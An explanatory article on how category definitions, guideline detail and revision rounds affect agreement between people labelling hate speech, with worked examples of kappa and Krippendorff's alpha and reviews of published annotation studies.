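# How category definitions affect agreement between people labelling hateful speech

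## How comments are labelled and how agreement is scored

Hate-speech detection uses software to find comments that attack or demean people because of a group they belong to. Platforms use it to pick out posts for moderators, and social scientists use it to measure how hostile an online discussion has become. Most detection systems are classifiers, programs that learn to label new comments from examples that people have already labelled. These people, called annotators, give each comment a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Annotators often disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from the comments and some from the annotators' own views, but a good part depends on how many categories there are, what order they come in, and how the instructions define each one.

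Researchers who claim that one definition works better than another usually base the claim on an agreement score, a single number that summarises how often annotators gave the same answers. These scores are easy to misread, especially when the category is rare, as hateful speech usually is.

### From comment to classifier

An invented comment under a news story on asylum might read, "Great, let another ten thousand in, our streets have never felt safer". Most readers will take this as sarcasm, but its literal meaning is a warm welcome to asylum seekers.

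Random collection would rarely bring in enough hateful material to be worth an annotator's time, so researchers search for it. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages. For 73 of them, researchers searched for particular words or hashtags. For 26, they collected what people sent to pages or accounts that attract abuse, and for 25, they collected posts by particular users (many datasets combine methods). The sarcastic asylum comment contains no slur, so a search for slurs would miss it, but a researcher who collected everything posted under asylum stories would find it and many others like it. The collection method therefore affects how common sarcasm is in the dataset.

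The researcher also chooses a label set, the list of categories available to annotators, which some papers call a taxonomy. Label sets differ in granularity, meaning how finely they divide the material. Wang and colleagues counted 34 datasets with a yes-or-no choice and 24 in which the annotator picks one of several exclusive categories. The largest group, 54 datasets, arranges its categories in a hierarchy, and 43 of those start with a yes-or-no question. An annotator who answers "no" never sees the finer labels. Suppose the asylum dataset has four categories on one level: hateful, supportive of asylum seekers, neutral, and unrelated to the topic. "Unrelated" is a residual category, used for material that fits none of the others.

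Annotators receive the label set in a longer document called the guidelines, which also contains a category definition for each label (the sentence or rule that fixes what belongs there), rules for hard cases, and examples. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set one standard that all annotators must apply, whatever their own views. A prescriptive rule for the asylum comment might read "label the intended meaning, not the literal one". In descriptive annotation, researchers ask for each annotator's own judgement and keep the differences as data. Disagreement in prescriptive annotation suggests that the standard is unclear or that annotators are not following it, while in descriptive annotation it may simply reflect that people read the same comment differently.

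Several annotators then label the comment, and they must work alone. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a text-analysis program, Krippendorff warns against letting annotators discuss how to interpret the instructions or settle their doubts by consensus. Both raise the score, but the higher score no longer indicates whether a new group with only the written guidelines would produce the same labels. He has the same concern about recruiting close acquaintances and about thorough but undocumented training. Wang and colleagues found that when researchers give each comment to only part of their pool of annotators, they usually assign two per comment. The most in any dataset was seven. In 13 datasets, at least one stage had a single annotator for each comment, so agreement could not be measured at that stage.

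Suppose three people label the asylum comment. Two choose "hateful" and one, taking it literally, chooses "supportive". The researcher then has to combine the three answers into one gold label, commonly by majority vote, which makes the comment "hateful". The survey found 48 datasets that used a simple majority rule, 27 that used extra annotators from outside the original group, eight that used a meeting to settle disagreements, and nine that excluded comments on which annotators disagreed. Excluding disagreements would remove the asylum comment and most others like it, leaving a dataset much easier to label than the discussion it came from. A researcher can also keep a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each category, which here is two thirds "hateful" and one third "supportive".

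The last step is training, in which a program feeds thousands of comments to the classifier and adjusts the classifier's weights until the outputs match the gold labels as closely as possible. If the researcher kept only the gold labels, the third annotator's label doesn't affect training, and the asylum comment counts as much as one that all three annotators found hateful.

### Datasets with different definitions of hate speech

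Datasets with "hate speech" in their titles label different things. Of the 135 datasets in the survey, 23 (17%) came with no definition, 71 (53%) used one from earlier work and 41 (30%) had their own. Wang and colleagues then compared what the stated definitions mention. Sixty per cent name the basis of the hate, such as an identity or a group membership. Fewer than half divide hate into subtypes like racism or threats, and fewer than half refer to intent, such as intent to incite violence.

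The asylum comment is not hate speech under a definition that requires incitement, since the writer calls for nothing. It may well be hate speech if the definition is based on demeaning people for who they are, provided the annotator counts asylum seekers as a relevant group and accepts that the joke insinuates that they bring crime. Two careful teams using different definitions could therefore give the comment opposite gold labels, each with perfect agreement inside the team. Definitions also change over time, so guidelines modelled on a platform's rules can go out of date. Meta and X, for example, have both changed their policies on transphobic hate speech.

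Wang and colleagues think this variety is unavoidable. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's notion of an "ideal type", a deliberately one-sided construct that an observer builds to make sense of a messy phenomenon. On this view, no definition of hate speech will ever be complete, and researchers do better to write down the assumptions behind their own than to look for a universal one. In an earlier survey of 64 datasets, published in 2021, Poletto and colleagues argued instead for shared frameworks and benchmarks. A shared framework would make agreement scores easier to compare, because scores from different datasets currently tend to describe how well people performed different tasks.

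### Correcting for chance

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators working independently give the same comment the same label. With two annotators, the simplest measure is raw or percent agreement, the share of comments they label the same way. Some studies still report only this measure. In *Gendered moral economies of sympathy after suicide in Arabic-language Facebook comments*, Tahat, AL-Tkhayneh and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,132 comments and reported raw agreement of 0.90 for their main variables combined and 0.83 for the frame through which a commenter interpreted the death. They correctly add that readers cannot calculate a chance-corrected score from those combined figures.

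The correction matters because annotators can match by coincidence. Imagine two people who read nothing and each mark seven comments in a hundred as hateful, at random. They would still match on about 87 of the hundred, nearly always because both had left the comment unmarked. Kappa, written κ, measures what is left once that coincidence is out of the way:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

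The numerator is the annotators' actual agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and the denominator is perfect agreement minus the agreement expected by chance. The score is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Several statistics share this form and differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's κ, from 1960, handles two annotators. For each category, it multiplies the share of comments that the first annotator put there by the share that the second put there, then adds up the products. The estimate therefore depends on how often each annotator uses each category, which Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider a serious flaw. For example, if two annotators differ on 30 of 100 comments and each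 labels 35 "hateful", κ is 0.34. If one instead labels 50 hateful and the other only 20, all of them among the first annotator's 50, they still differ on 30 comments, but κ rises to 0.40 even though they now disagree about how common hateful comments are.

Fleiss's κ can measure agreement among more than two annotators. For each comment, it takes the proportion of annotator pairs who chose the same label. The three annotators of the asylum comment form three pairs, and one pair agrees, so the comment scores one third. Observed agreement is the average of these proportions over all comments, and chance agreement is calculated from the frequency of each category, pooled across annotators. Despite its name, Fleiss's κ generalises Scott's π, an older two-annotator statistic that pools the annotators' category frequencies in the same way. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide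 to agreement measures for language data, that Fleiss's κ requires the same number of labels for every comment.

That requirement is awkward in practice. People skip comments or drop out halfway, and in a large crowdsourced pool some comments end up with five labels and others with two. Krippendorff's alpha, written α, copes with the gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

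α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The calculation uses pairs of labels within each comment. The asylum comment has three labels, which form six ordered pairs, of which two match and four do not. Each pair gets a weight of one half, so that the comment counts for its three labels. A comment with five labels counts for five. A comment with only one label forms no pairs and is excluded. Expected disagreement is calculated from all the paired labels together, regardless of who assigned them. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, four annotators sort twelve items, and 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. He discards one label that has no pair, keeps the remaining 40 and gets an α of 0.74.

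For two annotators with complete data, α is equivalent to Scott's π in large samples, as Hayes and Krippendorff say. James describes it as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's κ, but for the pair who used "hateful" 50 times and 20 times, α is 0.34 and κ is 0.40. α and κ nearly coincide when the two annotators use each category about as often as each other, which is probably why people so often treat them as interchangeable.

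α can also give partial credit for near misses when the categories form a scale, such as degrees of severity. This can change the score a great deal. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale of how competitive a political candidate seemed. Treated as an ordered scale, the ratings gave an α of 0.76; treated as four unrelated categories, the same ratings gave 0.48. A paper that reports α without saying which version it used has left out something the reader needs.

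How high should the score be? Krippendorff's recommended thresholds, which Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, set out, are:

- 0.80 or above: satisfactory agreement.
- 0.67 to 0.79: good enough for tentative conclusions only.
- Below 0.67: poor agreement, and usually too unreliable a basis for conclusions.

Other scales are more lenient, and James notes that none is universally accepted. Scores are also less precise than the thresholds suggest. For the 40 newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated the uncertainty by resampling the data thousands of times. The 95% interval for α ran from 0.71 to 0.81, and the probability that the true value was below 0.80 was about 95%. A different set of 40 articles might have produced a score on the other side of a threshold, even with the same raters and instructions.

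### What a rare category does to the score

Suppose two annotators each decide whether 100 comments belong in a category, and they disagree on six. The table shows κ for a category that each annotator assigns to seven comments and for one that each assigns to fifty.

| | Rare category | Common category |
|---|---|---|
| Comments each annotator puts in the category | 7 | 50 |
| Comments both put in | 4 | 47 |
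| Comments both leave out | 90 | 47 |
| Comments they disagree on | 6 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| κ | 0.54 | 0.88 |

For the rare category, chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87. The annotators' agreement was 0.94, which is 0.07 above chance out of a possible 0.13. For the common category, chance agreement is 0.50, so the same 0.94 is 0.44 above chance out of a possible 0.50. These ratios are 0.54 and 0.88, and α gives the same values. By Krippendorff's thresholds, the labels for the rare category are too unreliable to use and those for the common category are satisfactory, although both sets contain the same number of disagreements.

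The rare-category score is also sensitive to single labels. If one label changes so that both annotators now apply the rare category to a comment they had disagreed on, κ for that category rises from 0.54 to 0.64. The same change in the common category raises κ from 0.88 to 0.90. When a paper reports that a revised definition raised κ by 0.1 on a category with a handful of examples, the whole improvement may come from one or two comments.

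Some researchers regard the low figure as a defect of the statistic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), an experiment in which language models annotated safety data, reports raw agreement next to α and κ because the corrected scores can be low when almost every answer is "no", even though the judges match most of the time. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that James describes as more stable for lopsided categories, estimates chance differently and gives 0.93 for the rare category and 0.88 for the common one, reversing their order. An older coefficient, Bennett's S, assumes that all categories are equally likely and gives 0.88 for both. Hayes and Krippendorff object that S rises with the number of categories on offer, whether or not they are used. For these same labels, adding eight categories that no annotator chooses would raise S to 0.93.

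The 0.54 still reflects a real problem. When the first annotator puts a comment in the rare category, the second agrees in four cases out of seven, compared with 47 out of 50 for the common category. κ reflects this difference, which raw agreement hides. For a classifier meant to find the rare comments, the four out of seven matters more than the 90 comments that both annotators left out, many of which were presumably easy. But the low κ doesn't show that the annotators were careless or the definition bad, because when a category is rare, chance agreement is so high that a few honest differences remove half of the possible agreement above chance.

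An overall score can hide the problem too. Suppose the same two annotators sort 100 comments about asylum into hostile, supportive and mocking. They agree on all 50 hostile comments. Each labels seven comments "mocking", but they share only four of those, and each labels the other's remaining three "supportive". κ is 0.89 over the whole label set but 0.54 for "mocking" alone. A dataset can therefore pass Krippendorff's strictest threshold even if its annotators agree poorly on one category, so it is worth scoring each category separately.

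### The same effect in real data

*Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman, 2026) looks for six rhetorical mechanisms in 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter/X during the 2024 US presidential election. One is action orientation, which covers posts that advocate or normalise harmful treatment of a group, such as calls for deportation. Another is negative evaluation, which covers contemptuous judgements that stop short of portraying the group as a threat or as less than human. Each mechanism appeared in an estimated 0.2% to 3% of posts, approximately, so a random sample of 100 would have contained at most one or two action-oriented posts. The researchers therefore used the language model GPT-5 to find likely examples and likely non-examples of each mechanism. Two trained annotators, who could not see GPT-5's answers, then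 independently labelled 100 posts for each mechanism.

The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The third follows from running the κ formula backwards.

| Mechanism | Raw agreement | κ | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanization | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Boundary construction ("us" and "them") | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Negative evaluation | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Threat construction | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
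| Action orientation | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Scapegoating | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The two annotators disagreed on seven comments in a hundred for both action orientation and negative evaluation, yet κ is 0.50 for action orientation and 0.73 for negative evaluation. The gap arises because the implied chance agreement is higher for action orientation. If the two annotators were similar in how often they used each category, each used action orientation about seven or eight times in a hundred and negative evaluation about fifteen or sixteen. They disagreed more often on boundary construction than on action orientation, but κ for boundary construction is far higher.

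Rarity doesn't explain every low κ in the table. Scapegoating has the same implied chance agreement as negative evaluation, but its κ is much lower because the annotators disagreed about it on 15 posts, compared with seven for negative evaluation. Someone revising these guidelines would therefore have good reason to start with the definition of scapegoating. For action orientation, it would make sense to find more examples and measure again first.

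Gerard and colleagues did add examples, but to test language models as annotators. They built a second set of 100 posts per mechanism and added confirmed cases, so that 36 of the 100 posts for action orientation were positive. On that set the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, reached a κ of 0.64 against the agreed human labels. The model's agreement with these labels can't be soundly compared with the agreement between the two humans, because the second set had several times as many positive posts and the researchers had removed the cases they could not resolve. The model's κ was higher than the 0.50 between the two humans, but its published error rates imply that it matched the human labels on only 82 posts out of 100, whereas the two humans had matched on 93.

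### Why scores from different datasets do not compare

Suppose two annotators each recognise 90% of the comments that belong in a category and wrongly include 3% of those that do not, making their mistakes independently. If half the comments in a sample belong, the annotators will agree on about 88% of comments, with a κ of 0.76. If only one in twenty belongs, they will agree on about 94%, but κ will fall to 0.53. Both changes come entirely from the mix of comments, since the annotators and guidelines are the same.

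For this reason, Hayes and Krippendorff require that the comments used for measuring agreement be a random sample, or close to one, of the material whose reliability is in question. Hate-speech researchers can meet that condition within a dataset by measuring agreement on a random part of it. The resulting score applies only to that dataset, not to the platform the comments came from or to a colleague's dataset built with a different keyword list. To test whether a definition improves agreement, a researcher needs to hold the comments fixed and change only the definition. If that isn't done, a report should at least include raw agreement, how often each annotator used each category, and a confidence interval alongside κ or α.

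Krippendorff distinguishes replicability, whether different people applying the same instructions produce the same labels, from accuracy, whether the labels match a trusted standard. κ and α measure only replicability. Accuracy would be stronger evidence, but trusted standards are rarely available, and if one covered the whole dataset, there would be no need to hire annotators. Nobody can look up the correct label for the asylum comment, for example, and even its writer might deny the sarcasm.

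James makes the related point that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material, while high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines. Such guidelines are easy to write. If the asylum dataset added the rule "go by the literal words and ignore tone", annotators would have almost nothing left to disagree about, and all three would label the comment "supportive of asylum seekers". κ would rise, quite possibly past 0.80, but the classifier would learn from a gold label that most readers of the comment would call wrong.

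## Short definitions, detailed guidelines and revision after trial rounds

An annotator labelling the sarcastic asylum comment has to decide whether hinting that asylum seekers bring crime is hateful, whether asylum seekers are among the groups the label covers, and whether a sarcastic remark counts. A category definition can settle these questions in advance. Otherwise, annotators have to decide alone, and they often disagree.

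### What a definition has to settle

The threshold at which unpleasant speech counts as hateful need not depend on severity. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. A tweet is hateful if it promotes violence against people, or attacks, abuses or threatens them, because of a characteristic such as race or gender. Insults and threats without that basis are only offensive. Under these rules, "Venezuelans are useless", one of their examples, is hateful, while a threat against a neighbour over a parking space is offensive.

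The definition also has to name the protected groups, and these lists differ. Twitter's rules in 2016 named ten characteristics, including race, religious affiliation and disability, but not politics or occupation. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*, also count parties, political movements and professions, so their category includes abuse of liberals or police officers, which Twitter's did not. Under their rules, a tweet about Trump doesn't indirectly refer to Republicans, but "Trumpsters" does refer to a group, his supporters. A company such as Levi Strauss is not an identity group.

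Some definitions of hate speech depend on what the writer feels or intends, and others on the likely effect of the words. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024), which breaks definitions into their components, includes a dictionary definition about speech "expressing hatred" and a legal one about speech likely to incite violence or prejudice. To label the asylum comment, an annotator would have to guess what the writer felt if using the dictionary definition, or how readers would react if using the legal one. People also interpret the definitions themselves differently. The three people who did the breakdown reached an average κ of only 0.64 to 0.75, depending on the pair.

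A one-sentence definition is too short to include rules for hard cases. If intent counts, for example, annotators need a rule for irony. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), coders mark whether a reply agrees with the post it answers, and they count ironic agreement as disagreement. Parent and colleagues distinguish criticism of a belief from criticism of the people who hold it, so they treat calling supporters of gun control stupid as identity abuse, but not the statement "Gun control is stupid".

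### Two experiments on definitions

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether a definition makes people agree. They searched for ten hashtags that can be used as insults and collected German tweets from early 2016, during the European refugee crisis. After they removed replies, near-duplicates and tweets with links or pictures, 541 remained. The researchers first labelled these themselves, in rotating pairs, and reached an α of only 0.38, although they knew the published definitions well.

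They then showed 20 tweets to 56 people in an online survey. Of these, 25 chosen at random saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. For each tweet, participants said whether it was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Agreement (α) ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and was not consistently higher in the group that saw the definition.

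The definition made people more willing to ban tweets. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets on average, compared with 17.6% in the other group. They also gave the same answer to the hate speech and banning questions in all but 18 of 500 cases, which Ross and colleagues take as a sign that people had shifted their own opinions towards the definition. A simpler explanation is that Twitter's text lists things users may not do, so anyone who had just decided that a tweet fell under it would have contradicted themselves by voting to keep the tweet. But the definition had little influence on which tweets looked hateful, as the share of participants who called each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the two groups.

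Twitter's definition also doesn't include refugees in its list of protected characteristics, though it includes national origin and religion, and it doesn't explain what makes an attack "direct". Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money", which generalises and may be unfair. Someone who had read the definition could still be unsure whether that sentence is hate speech.

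In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested detailed guidelines, which Ross and colleagues had not done. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups were asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The control group had a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. The prescriptive group had a link to detailed guidelines, and its prompt also asked people to disregard their personal feelings.

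| Group | What annotators received | Raw agreement | Fleiss's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A request for their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The prescriptive group's higher agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Differences in how common the hateful label was don't explain it either, since solving the κ formula for chance agreement gives roughly 0.7 in all three groups. The posts that divided annotators also did not differ systematically between the control and descriptive groups. People given a one-sentence definition seem to have relied on their own feelings, although the question they answered was about criteria.

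### How the two results fit together

Short definitions failed to produce good agreement in both experiments. The control group's sentence is similar to Twitter's paragraph in that both name a kind of behaviour and a kind of target, and leave the annotator to decide what counts as either. Ross and colleagues concluded that people need more detailed instructions, but they did not test this on a group that had them. The prescriptive group did have detailed instructions, and its κ of 0.78 suggests that Ross and colleagues were right.

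Both experiments were small, though. With 20 tweets, Ross and colleagues could easily have missed a modest improvement. Röttger and colleagues had more posts, but they used only those on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. Their annotators were all UK-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The difference between the groups is convincing, but the κ values are little guide to how much annotators would agree on ordinary comments.

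A bigger limitation is that the effects of the different parts of the detailed guidelines cannot be separated. The prescriptive group received definitions, explanations, examples and rules for particular cases all at once, along with a request, absent from the control group's prompt, to disregard personal feelings. If many of the 200 posts raised the same question, such as whether a slur used between friends counts, one rule on that point could account for most of the gain. Neither experiment compares two versions of a single phrase, so researchers cannot use the results to determine whether "attacks" works better than "demeans".

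An experiment on biased news reporting comes closer to separating the effect of a definition's content from the effect of its length. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people in the United States rate news articles on a six-point scale for four kinds of bias. For each kind, a participant saw one of six definitions, which covered three concepts in a short and a long version. Ratings varied with the concept. For linguistic bias, the same 300 articles averaged 3.77 when the definition was about word choice and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The length of the definition had a detectable effect only for linguistic bias, and that effect was small.

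α was 0.40 with the long definitions and 0.35 with the short ones. That is a slim gain, considering that the 95% interval for the overall figure of 0.39 runs from 0.34 to 0.44. This may look like a contradiction of Röttger and colleagues, but the long versions only explained and illustrated the same concept. They were not meant to change what counted as bias. Detailed hate speech guidelines normally do add such decisions, and my reading of the two results together would be too strong if it went further than this: extra rulings probably help more than extra explanation. Participants also rated all 24 definitions about equally clear, so asking annotators whether they understand a definition is a poor substitute for measuring whether they agree.

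Length alone doesn't help with legal texts either. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), annotators studied Greek, Italian and UK law and then judged whether tweets were prosecutable hate speech. Average agreement was 0.42 under Italian law and 0.43 under UK law. Statutes leave a lot to the judgement of courts, and annotators have to make those judgements themselves.

Narrow questions can still produce low agreement scores. In *HateModerate* (2023), annotators checked whether a post matched a single moderation rule. They agreed on about 90% of the hateful examples and 91% of the non-hateful ones, yet α was 0.52 for the hateful examples and 0.81 for the non-hateful ones. Chance agreement was much higher for the hateful examples, probably because nearly all the answers were the same.

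### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Röttger and colleagues ran their experiment to illustrate their broader argument that researchers should decide openly between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. A company that moderates posts under its own policy needs a classifier that applies that policy, whatever individual annotators think of it. One such policy, the guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

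Prescriptive annotation also makes disagreement useful for quality control, since researchers can trace it to an annotator's mistake or a gap in the guidelines and correct the problem. Outsiders can also read the written standard and object to it.

The main objection is that somebody has to choose the standard. Wang and colleagues point out that the researchers' own frame of reference shapes the categories even when the guidelines discourage annotators from using theirs. Röttger and colleagues accept this and warn that the choice may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. They also accept that no guidelines can cover every comment, so annotators will always need some personal judgement.

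Descriptive annotation assumes that there may be no single right answer. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) treats each label as a valid expression of one person's perspective, not as an error against a standard. The data can show which comments people disagree about and how acceptable different users would find a moderation decision. For the asylum comment, a descriptive dataset would record that one person in three read it literally, which a researcher studying sarcasm might want to know.

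This approach needs many annotators, because two or three labels per comment can't represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention a toxicity study that collected labels from 641 people but could afford to do so for only 15 posts. It is also hard to tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless label. κ loses its usual meaning too, because a low score may accurately reflect disagreement among the public. A majority vote would discard the differences that the researcher paid to collect, as Wang and colleagues note.

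Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets and found that some follow neither approach clearly. One has eleven detailed criteria for hate speech, but they include whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag, which is a matter of opinion. Another, which supplied the 200 posts for their own experiment, has a brief definition that depends partly on the writer's perceived intent. Disagreement in such datasets is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the annotators were reporting their own views or trying to apply a rule.

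### The revision cycle

Nobody can foresee every hard case, so researchers who choose prescriptive annotation usually write their guidelines in several drafts. Several annotators independently label a trial batch using the first draft. The researchers then compare the answers, preferably one category at a time, to find pairs of labels that annotators confuse. In the asylum dataset, they might find that annotators often confuse "hateful" with "supportive", and reading the comments would show that sarcasm was the cause.

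The annotators then discuss the cases. The one who chose "supportive" might explain that the draft didn't cover tone, and the researcher adds a rule to label the intended meaning. Everyone labels a new batch independently, and the researcher measures agreement again. The comments need to be new because annotators may remember what the group decided about the old ones.

Details of the cycle vary. Parent and colleagues mostly discussed general problems, such as where identity abuse ends and other abuse begins, rather than individual posts. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that the same experts label again after the revision and that κ reach at least 0.8, and says that two rounds are usually enough. For *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of online gender-based violence, the researchers met the annotators after each of the first two batches. The annotators relabelled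 the earlier items once the guidelines had changed, because otherwise the same label would have one definition in the earlier items and another in the later ones.

Repeating trial rounds until agreement passes a threshold can overstate agreement. Tonneau and colleagues had each annotator label 100 posts and repeated the exercise until α reached 0.7. A score from 100 posts varies by chance, so a team using this rule will sometimes stop after a lucky round. In the main phase, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but an average of only 0.7% of those tweets were hateful, so the annotators could have disagreed about every hateful tweet and still reached that figure.

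Disagreement that remains after revision may come from unclear guidelines or from difficult comments. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes using about 50 trial items to find missing rules before five people label each item. All five chose different labels for only about 1% of items, which the paper offers as evidence that the guidelines were clear and that the remaining disagreement comes from borderline cases. This evidence is weak, because even five people picking at random from five equally likely labels would all pick different ones less than 4% of the time.

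### Agreement before and after revision

Reported gains in agreement are often large, but they come from quite different comparisons. The cleanest example is from outside hate speech. For *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators labelled three successive batches of 50 documents, with a discussion and a revision of the guidelines after each. Fleiss's κ rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then to 0.88. Each batch was new, so the annotators could not have been repeating answers they had already agreed on, although the last batch may have been easier.

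*Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) reports a failed first attempt to label the Turkish Hate Map, a dataset of 52,000 entries from the discussion site Ekşi Sözlük. Three annotators labelled each entry as hate, offensive, neutral or civilized. Their agreement was 61.2 out of 100 on the intraclass correlation coefficient, a measure designed for numerical ratings. They had marked many offensive entries as neutral despite profanity and mockery, apparently because they agreed with the opinion and overlooked the tone. The researchers discarded all the labels and wrote longer guidelines with many examples of borderline cases, such as light and heavy profanity. Agreement in the second round was 91.2. The new guidelines probably explain much of the improvement, but having a whole round of work rejected may also have made people more careful.

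In *Stigma and Support in Online Sexual Violence Narratives on Reddit* (Bandela, Bindal and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled posts for kinds of stigma and replies for kinds of support. A post could have more than one label. The paper reports κ for each category in three successive rounds, and describes discussion and refinement of the guidelines over those rounds.

| Category | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
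|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced stigma (blame or disbelief from others) | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Internalized stigma (shame or self-blame) | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Anticipated stigma (fear of being judged) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Structural stigma (legal or cultural barriers) | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Information support | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Emotional support | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Esteem support (validation or encouragement) | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
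| Group interaction (shared experience) | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Agreement on all four kinds of stigma improved in both later rounds, probably not by chance. Agreement on internalized and anticipated stigma still ended below 0.67, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Annotators have to infer shame or fear from the way someone tells a story, while a legal obstacle is usually stated in the text.

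Agreement improved less consistently for the support categories. Emotional support ended lower than it began, and esteem support and group interaction fell between the second and third rounds. Some of these categories had little room to improve. These changes also give a rough idea of how much κ can move for reasons unrelated to the guidelines, but Bandela and colleagues do not report the batch sizes, which would help readers judge this. I would not read much into a change of 0.05 in any single row.

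In *PejorativITy*, Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024) studied Italian words such as *balena*, which means "whale" but is also an insult for a fat woman. Two groups of three annotators first labelled tweets without guidelines, 50 tweets per group. Agreement (α) on whether the word was pejorative was 0.48 in one group and 0.33 in the other. Agreement on whether the tweet was misogynous was 0.50 in both.

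The annotators' feedback produced five rules:

- A tweet with too little context to interpret is neutral.
- A compliment that treats a woman as an object, such as calling her a doll, is pejorative.
- An insulting word aimed at a thing, such as a sour reply, is neutral.
- An insulting word aimed at a man is pejorative.
- An insulting word in reported speech is pejorative, even if the tweet rejects the insult.

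With these rules, all six annotators labelled the 50 most debated tweets, and α was 0.53. Muti and colleagues call this an improvement, but the before and after figures are hard to compare. The most disputed tweets should produce a lower score than a mixed batch, but the annotators had helped to produce rules for these same tweets, which should raise it. A fresh batch would have avoided both problems. One person then labelled all 1,200 tweets in the corpus, so the 0.53 applies to the trial and not to the published labels.

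*X-MuTeST* (2026) has a similar weakness. Its annotators marked the words that made a post hateful, and initial agreement was between 61% and 80%. Agreement rose after extra guidance sessions, but the annotators were relabelling the same dataset.

Revising guidelines doesn't always produce high agreement. After several cycles, Parent and colleagues' five annotators reached a κ of 0.54 for the type of abuse. Identity abuse and other abuse were almost equally common in the final data, so the rarity of a category doesn't explain the score. The tweets came from a collection of implicit abuse, and many of the most disputed ones were replies to posts that the annotators couldn't see, a lack of context that no rule about identity groups could fix.

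### Private conventions

Krippendorff's warning about undocumented training applies to these discussions too. Two people who talk through a hundred comments may settle on unwritten rules, such as never labelling jokes about politicians as hateful. Their κ will then rise even though the guidelines have not improved.

For *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models*, Gao and Huang (2017) collected all 1,528 comments from ten discussion threads on the Fox News website. Two native English speakers discussed the task and practised, then labelled 648 comments from four threads with a κ of 0.98. If hateful comments were as common in those threads as in the whole dataset, the two annotators disagreed on only about five comments. Gao and Huang call the score surprisingly high and attribute it to the thorough discussions.

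Their paper defines hate speech in a single sentence, as language that explicitly or implicitly threatens or demeans people because of some facet of their identity. Many of the comments were hard to classify. One reads "Merkel would never say NO", which looks harmless until the reader learns that it appeared under an article about a German rape law. The definition alone is unlikely to have led two people to the same answer on nearly all such comments, since Röttger and colleagues' control group, given a comparable sentence, reached a κ of 0.15.

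Some of that gap has other causes. The Fox News annotators labelled complete threads, including the easy comments, while Röttger and colleagues chose posts that people had already disagreed about. Gao and Huang also preserved the articles and surrounding comments and published guidelines alongside the data, but they did not test whether a new pair of annotators would agree with the first. A single annotator labelled the remaining 880 comments, and any unwritten convention the first pair shared would have carried over into those labels unnoticed.

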